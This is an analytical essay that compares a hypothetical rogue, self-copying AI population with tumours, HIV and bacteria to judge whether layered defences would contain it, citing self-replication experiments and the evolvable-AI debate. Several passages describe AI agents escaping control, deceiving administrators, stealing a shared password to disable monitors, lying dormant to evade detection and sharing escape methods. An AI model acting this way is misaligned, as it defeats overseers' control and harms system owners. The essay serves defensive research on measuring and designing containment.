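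Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on such devices to double over days, not minutes, which gives defenders more time. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by another botnet, Mirai, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. If the quarantined customers' infections were removed at a constant rate, they halved about every four days. With clean-up at that rate, a population of copies that would otherwise double every three days would take about two weeks to double, and one that would otherwise double every week would shrink.

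### What nobody has shown

As of late 2026, there is no well-documented case of an AI population sustaining itself outside its developers' control. Palisade's longest chain had three steps, and the researchers could stop it at any time. Clark's *Import AI 467* describes another prototype, built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs its model on the GPUs of the machines it infects and so needs no outside server. It was also an experiment. An undetected case is still possible, since OpenAI took 11 days to notice what agents on its own systems were doing.

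There is also little evidence that copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies (heritable variation). Palisade's agents set up each copy with different folders and startup files, but there is no evidence that these differences affected how well the copy could spread. Copying a file of weights normally reproduces it exactly, so a copied model does not acquire mutations the way a dividing cell does.

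Anthropic let each generation of a model use information from earlier attempts. Kopalnia Wiedzy reports that the success rate of installation rose from 45% in the first generation to 61–84% in later ones, without any retraining. Copies can therefore inherit useful information even if their weights never change. But researchers designed the experiment for this purpose, and copies can improve through shared notes without some lines of copies outgrowing others.

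Selection would require variants that differ in how many lasting copies they leave, and enough generations for the more successful ones to take over. Nobody has demonstrated this in AI agents that spread by themselves. Even Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who consider the evolution of AI a grave threat, write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

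## Whether a rogue AI population would resemble a tumour or a virus

Defenders often protect computers with several layers, such as a login check, a monitor for unusual traffic and an identity check on anyone who rents GPUs. If an AI copy that gets past one layer usually fails at another, the multiplication argument applies to these layers too. Researchers have only begun to discuss whether a rogue AI population would respond to layered defences as HIV responds to combined drugs or as a solid tumour does.

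### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* reprints the abstract, which distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and those that spread best become common whether or not anyone wants them.

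*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the researchers' main warning that any imperfect control on reproduction strongly favours traits that escape it. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. The researchers conclude that people need complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

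The paper also compares AI with cancer, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Cancer cells can reuse developmental programs already in the patient's genome, and bacteria can take resistance genes from other bacteria. An AI system could likewise borrow existing code instead of waiting for a useful random change. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and then look for code that provides them. Lung cancers that turn into small-cell cancer fit the comparison because their cells switch on genes they already have. But the comparison is about where new abilities come from, so it doesn't show whether three defences would work much better than one.

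In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that today's AI is domesticated. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and keeps the better versions, but Boudry regards this as breeding because people chose the coding tests that decide which versions are better. Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls open-weight models centrally. Boudry answers that dog breeding had no central control either, since thousands of separate breeders produced the different kinds of dog.

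Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually and reproduce without human control, either by accident or because someone releases them. He agrees that attempts to eradicate them would favour the copies that are hardest to remove. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so the breeders' tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against a serious threat. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years. He adds that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from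 air pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry has the stronger case about the present, since nobody has shown AI agents evolving by themselves. The two sides are more evenly matched on what would happen after an escape, and both may overstate how likely imperfect control is to produce resistance. Good combinations of HIV drugs never clear the infection, but they seldom lead to resistance because they leave so few viruses multiplying. Imperfect control is much more likely to fail when the survivors keep multiplying and can easily produce resistant variants.

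### Fewer copies than cancer cells, and less variation

The experiments on self-copying used test networks with few or no defences, so the comparison that follows is analysis, not a finding.

A rogue AI population would be far smaller than a population of cancer cells or viruses. A patient with metastases has at least a billion cancer cells, and HIV infects about 10⁸ new cells a day. Even a botnet of two million TV boxes could run only about 130,000 copies of a small model. If one copy in a million could get past all the defences, a population of that size would contain an average of 0.13 such copies.

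However, a copy can make many attempts. A cancer cell that lacks the right mutation usually dies under an effective drug, but an agent that fails to break into one machine can try another way, unless someone removes it. At the speed of Anthropic's test, a copy on TV boxes writes about 24,000 words a day. If that is enough for ten attempts, 130,000 copies would make 1.3 million attempts a day, which is still about a hundredth of the number of cells that HIV infects a day. Copies on GPUs would be much faster but fewer.

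Tumours often contain resistant cells before treatment starts. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so no copy starts with weights that give it an advantage over the others. But people can retrain open-weight models, for example to stop them refusing requests, so different versions could exist before any escaped.

Copies can also differ in ways that do not involve the weights. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS* (Rana and Singh, 2026), lists prompts, memories, tools and code among the things an agent could pass on. Simple programs have evolved in Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, where they competed for memory and processor time. According to The Brighter Side of News, parasites evolved that saved effort by taking what they needed from neighbouring programs, which then evolved resistance. It is not yet known whether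 differences in notes or tools could have similar effects among language models.

### Three defences with one weakness

Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, each face a login check, a traffic monitor and an identity check for renting GPUs. Each defence misses one agent in 1,000 (an invented rate), and an agent escapes if it gets past all three.

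| How the defences fail | Chance that a given agent escapes | Expected escapes among 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000012 |
| One agent in a million finds a weakness common to all three | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0012 |
| One agent in 1,000 finds a weakness common to all three | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 |

The shared weakness might be an administrator's password, which lets an agent log in, switch off the monitor and approve its own rental. If one agent in 1,000 can steal it, three defences protect no better than one, and a fourth under the same administrator would add nothing. Even if only one agent in a million can find the shared weakness, escape is still a thousand times more likely than if the defences were independent.

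A stolen password that gets an agent past several defences is the security equivalent of cross-resistance. Deception could have the same effect, because an agent that persuades the administrator to make an exception gets past every defence that the administrator controls. An agent that is unusually good at hacking is also more likely to beat each defence, so an agent that beats one is more likely to beat the others, even if the defences share no weakness.

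The average of 1.2 escapes can describe different risks. If the agents succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − e⁻¹·², or 70%. If they all behave identically, there is a one in 1,000 chance that all 1,200 escape, and otherwise none does. The average is still 1.2, but it comes entirely from the rare case in which they all escape, much as a few tumours with early mutations account for most doubly resistant cells. Real agents probably fall in between. In Palisade's experiment, the same model succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

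The multiplication also assumes that an agent has to beat all three defences in a single attempt. If it can instead retry each defence without limit and keep any access it gains, it needs an average of 1,000 attempts per defence, or 3,000 in total, rather than a billion. A defence that detects and removes an intruder therefore protects much better than one that only blocks it. Similarly, giving cancer drugs one after another can let a tumour become resistant to each in turn.

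### Changing behaviour and sharing discoveries

A language model can adapt within a single run because its output depends on the text it receives. If that text shows that a monitor counts connections, the model can make fewer of them without any change to its weights. This resembles phenotypic plasticity in tumours more than the mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs.

A rogue copy could also stay dormant as a file of weights on a disk, which needs no GPU and sends no traffic, so a monitor that looks for activity would not find it. The closer comparison for dormant copies is latent HIV, which returns when treatment stops. If the model is open-weight, removing every rogue copy would not be enough, because anyone could download the model again and release it. Defenders might have to aim for long-term control instead of eradication, as doctors do with HIV.

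AI agents can share discoveries far more widely than cancer cells or viruses can share mutations. A cancer cell passes a mutation to its descendants, and two variants of HIV can combine their mutations only when they infect the same cell. An agent could send a method that works to every other copy it can reach, which is closer to how bacteria exchange resistance genes.

Large groups of agents already work this way when people ask them to. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of about 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The agents shared intermediate findings and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

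In the example with a common weakness, an average of 1.2 agents would find the way out. If one of them told the others, all 1,200 could escape. But if defenders blocked the channel the agents use to communicate, each agent would have to find the weakness for itself.

### Telling rogue copies from permitted ones

Side effects limit the doses of cancer drugs, and defenders against rogue AIs face a similar problem. A rogue copy may use the same model and hardware as a paying customer, so measures against the copy could also disrupt the customer's service.

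Suppose a cloud company hosts 10 million permitted agents and 1,000 rogue ones, and its monitor flags 99% of the rogue agents and 0.1% of the permitted ones. It would flag 990 rogue agents and 10,000 permitted ones, so if the company shut down every flagged agent, most of them would belong to legitimate customers. Making the monitor less sensitive would let more rogue agents through. Adding monitors would make the side effects worse, because three monitors that make independent mistakes would together flag almost 30,000 permitted agents.

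The company could instead shut down only agents that two monitors both flag. If the monitors' errors are independent, it would catch 980 rogue agents and stop only about ten permitted ones. But a rogue agent could then escape by evading either monitor. Similarly, when colorectal cancer is treated with a combination of BRAF and EGFR inhibitors, resistance to either drug is enough to make the treatment fail.

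HIV drugs avoid much of this trade-off because they are so selective. Rana and Singh propose signed, revocable agents as a possible equivalent for AI. A permitted agent would carry a digital signature that is hard to forge, and a computer could refuse to run any agent without one. This would protect only the computers that check signatures, and an agent might steal a valid signature.

### Why a rogue population might be easier to treat than a tumour

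Because an AI can be copied exactly, defenders who captured a copy of a rogue AI could restart it from the same state thousands of times and try a different defence each time, whereas doctors can test only one first treatment on each patient's cancer. What the defenders learned would apply to every copy with the same weights, at least until the copies acquired different notes or tools.

A copy of a large model needs scarce hardware to run on, no matter how it evades detection. Cloud companies could look for unexplained use of their GPU servers and cut off the accounts responsible. In this respect the population resembles a leukaemia whose cells all depend on one fusion protein. The defenders' advantage will shrink if small models become reliable enough to spread on household devices.

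Software companies can often fix a known weakness in days and send the fix to millions of computers, whereas a drug against a new kind of resistance usually takes years to develop. Boudry relies on this speed when he points out that antivirus companies update their products long before a new computer virus has infected every machine. But many cheap devices never receive updates, and ordinary computer viruses cannot study a new defence and work out a way past it. The history of computer viruses is therefore encouraging about patching in general, but it is weaker evidence that patching would work against agents that can plan.

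These advantages are greatest soon after an escape, when the copies probably come from one model and need large servers. They matter less if several models escape, or if new copies keep escaping while defenders remove the old ones.

### When new copies keep escaping

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, shows how a rogue population can grow even when every group of escaped copies dies out. The model follows a permitted population that makes new copies of itself, a few of which become rogue:

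*U*ₜ₊₁ = *bU*ₜ + *cH*ₜ

*H*ₜ is the number of permitted copies in generation *t*, and *U*ₜ is the number of rogue copies. Each rogue copy leaves an average of *b* rogue copies in the next generation, and each permitted copy produces an average of *c* new rogue copies. If *b* is below 1, the rogue copies would die out unless more permitted copies escaped.

An example population starts with 10,000 permitted copies and no rogue ones, with *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.001. If the permitted population stays the same size, ten copies become rogue in each generation and the rogue population levels off at 20. If the permitted population grows by 10% per generation, it reaches about 1.2 million after 50 generations, and the rogue population reaches almost 2,000, even though defenders remove rogue copies just as effectively.

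Defences against escaped copies reduce *b*, but defenders also need to reduce *c*, the rate of new escapes. Cadotte compares this with cancer. The body already controls cell division in several ways, but a lineage of cells can grow if it has one way around those controls. Controls on AI would likewise have to cover every way a new copy can arise, including launching another instance, moving to another computer and modifying an existing system.

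### Defences that an agent has studied

An AI agent can read a defence's documentation, test it and write a program to get past it, whereas a tumour or a virus cannot examine a drug and plan how to resist it. A defence that misses one agent in 1,000 today may miss far more once agents have had time to study it. An agent that faces several defences can also look for a weakness they share.

This weakens the main protection that a combination offers, which is that members able to survive it are rare at the start. Lo and Zhao model a population whose members choose between two actions, A and B. In each generation, only one action succeeds, and members that chose the other leave no offspring. If A succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose it. A lineage in which a share *f* choose A loses this much growth per generation:

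*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose that a new defence makes A succeed 90% of the time, while most lineages still split evenly between A and B. The formula gives a loss of 0.37, so a lineage that splits 90 to 10 grows relative to them by an average of about 44% per generation. If that lineage starts as one member in a million, natural selection needs about 38 generations to make it as common as the rest, or about 75 if it starts as one in a trillion. If the population is too small to contain even one such member, selection cannot make the lineage common.

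If individuals improve their behaviour and pass on what they learn, the population can adapt without waiting for a rare lineage to take over. Lo and Zhao find that it adapts even faster when agents create several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided they learn effectively enough. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed grows as about twice the logarithm of the number of variants, so each doubling of that number adds the same amount. For harder problems, the gain approaches a limit. These are mathematical results, and nobody has measured such speeds in a rogue population.

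In the model, when agents judge their variants by the wrong measure, searching harder only takes them to the wrong behaviour faster. Defenders might exploit this by hiding which defence stopped a copy, or by setting up decoy computers that make a failed method look successful. A cancer cell cannot be misled in this way, because it does not choose its mutations. These tricks might not work for long, because the copies that actually survive would still become more common.

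Defenders could also change defences often, so that agents have less time to study each one. Cadotte shows that this can backfire. Suppose there are two types of copy, X and Y. Under defence 1, each X leaves two copies of type Y, and each Y leaves none. Under defence 2, each Y leaves two copies of type X, and each X leaves none. Either defence alone wipes out the population within two generations. But if defenders alternate them, a population that starts with type X under defence 1 doubles every generation. The example proves only that this can happen, but that is reason enough for defenders to test a rotation as a whole.

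Planning also changes how a population evolves. In an earlier paper, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, according to the abstract in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. They had human breeders in mind, but the reasoning also applies to AI agents that redesign themselves. The more they do so, the less we can learn about them from tumours and viruses.

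### What measurement would decide

The properties point in different directions, and a different measurement would test each one.

| Property of a rogue AI population | Closest comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Much smaller than a tumour or an HIV infection | Attempts that a copy makes before defenders remove it |
| Variation before defenders act | Less than in either, if all copies come from one model | Whether different notes, tools or versions change how many lasting copies an agent leaves |
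| One skill that defeats several defences | Tumour | Success against each defence alone and against all of them together |
| Change of behaviour without inheritance | Tumour, although dormant copies resemble latent HIV | Success of the same weights before and after meeting a defence |
| Sharing of solutions | Bacteria | Success with and without a way to communicate |
| Likeness to permitted systems | Tumour | Permitted agents wrongly stopped when a defence is strong enough to work |

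Rana and Singh propose checking whether an agent system has the ingredients for evolution: copying, inheritance, variation, selection and access to outside resources. They also want developers to record which version of a system descends from which. This would help determine whether a population is evolving, but a population that never evolves can still escape through a weakness common to all its defences. The most informative measurement is therefore how much the defences' failures overlap.

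Testing all the defences together cannot prove they are independent. If no agent escapes in 3,000 runs, the true escape rate is probably below one in 1,000. Confirming a rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion runs.

Testing two defences at a time would take far fewer runs. Researchers could collect 100 runs in which an agent got past the login check and count how many of those agents also evaded the traffic monitor. If the monitor misses one agent in 1,000 regardless of what happened at the login check, the expected count is 0.1. If ten agents evade it, the pair is a hundred times weaker than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

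Researchers would then need to repeat the test after letting the agents study the defences and share what they learned. Layered defences could work as HIV drugs do if getting past one defence still didn't make an agent more likely to get past the next, and if the defences could run at full strength without stopping many permitted agents. If most agents that got past one defence also got past the others, adding more defences of the same kind would help as little as adding a third drug against a tumour that a single mutation has already made resistant to all three.
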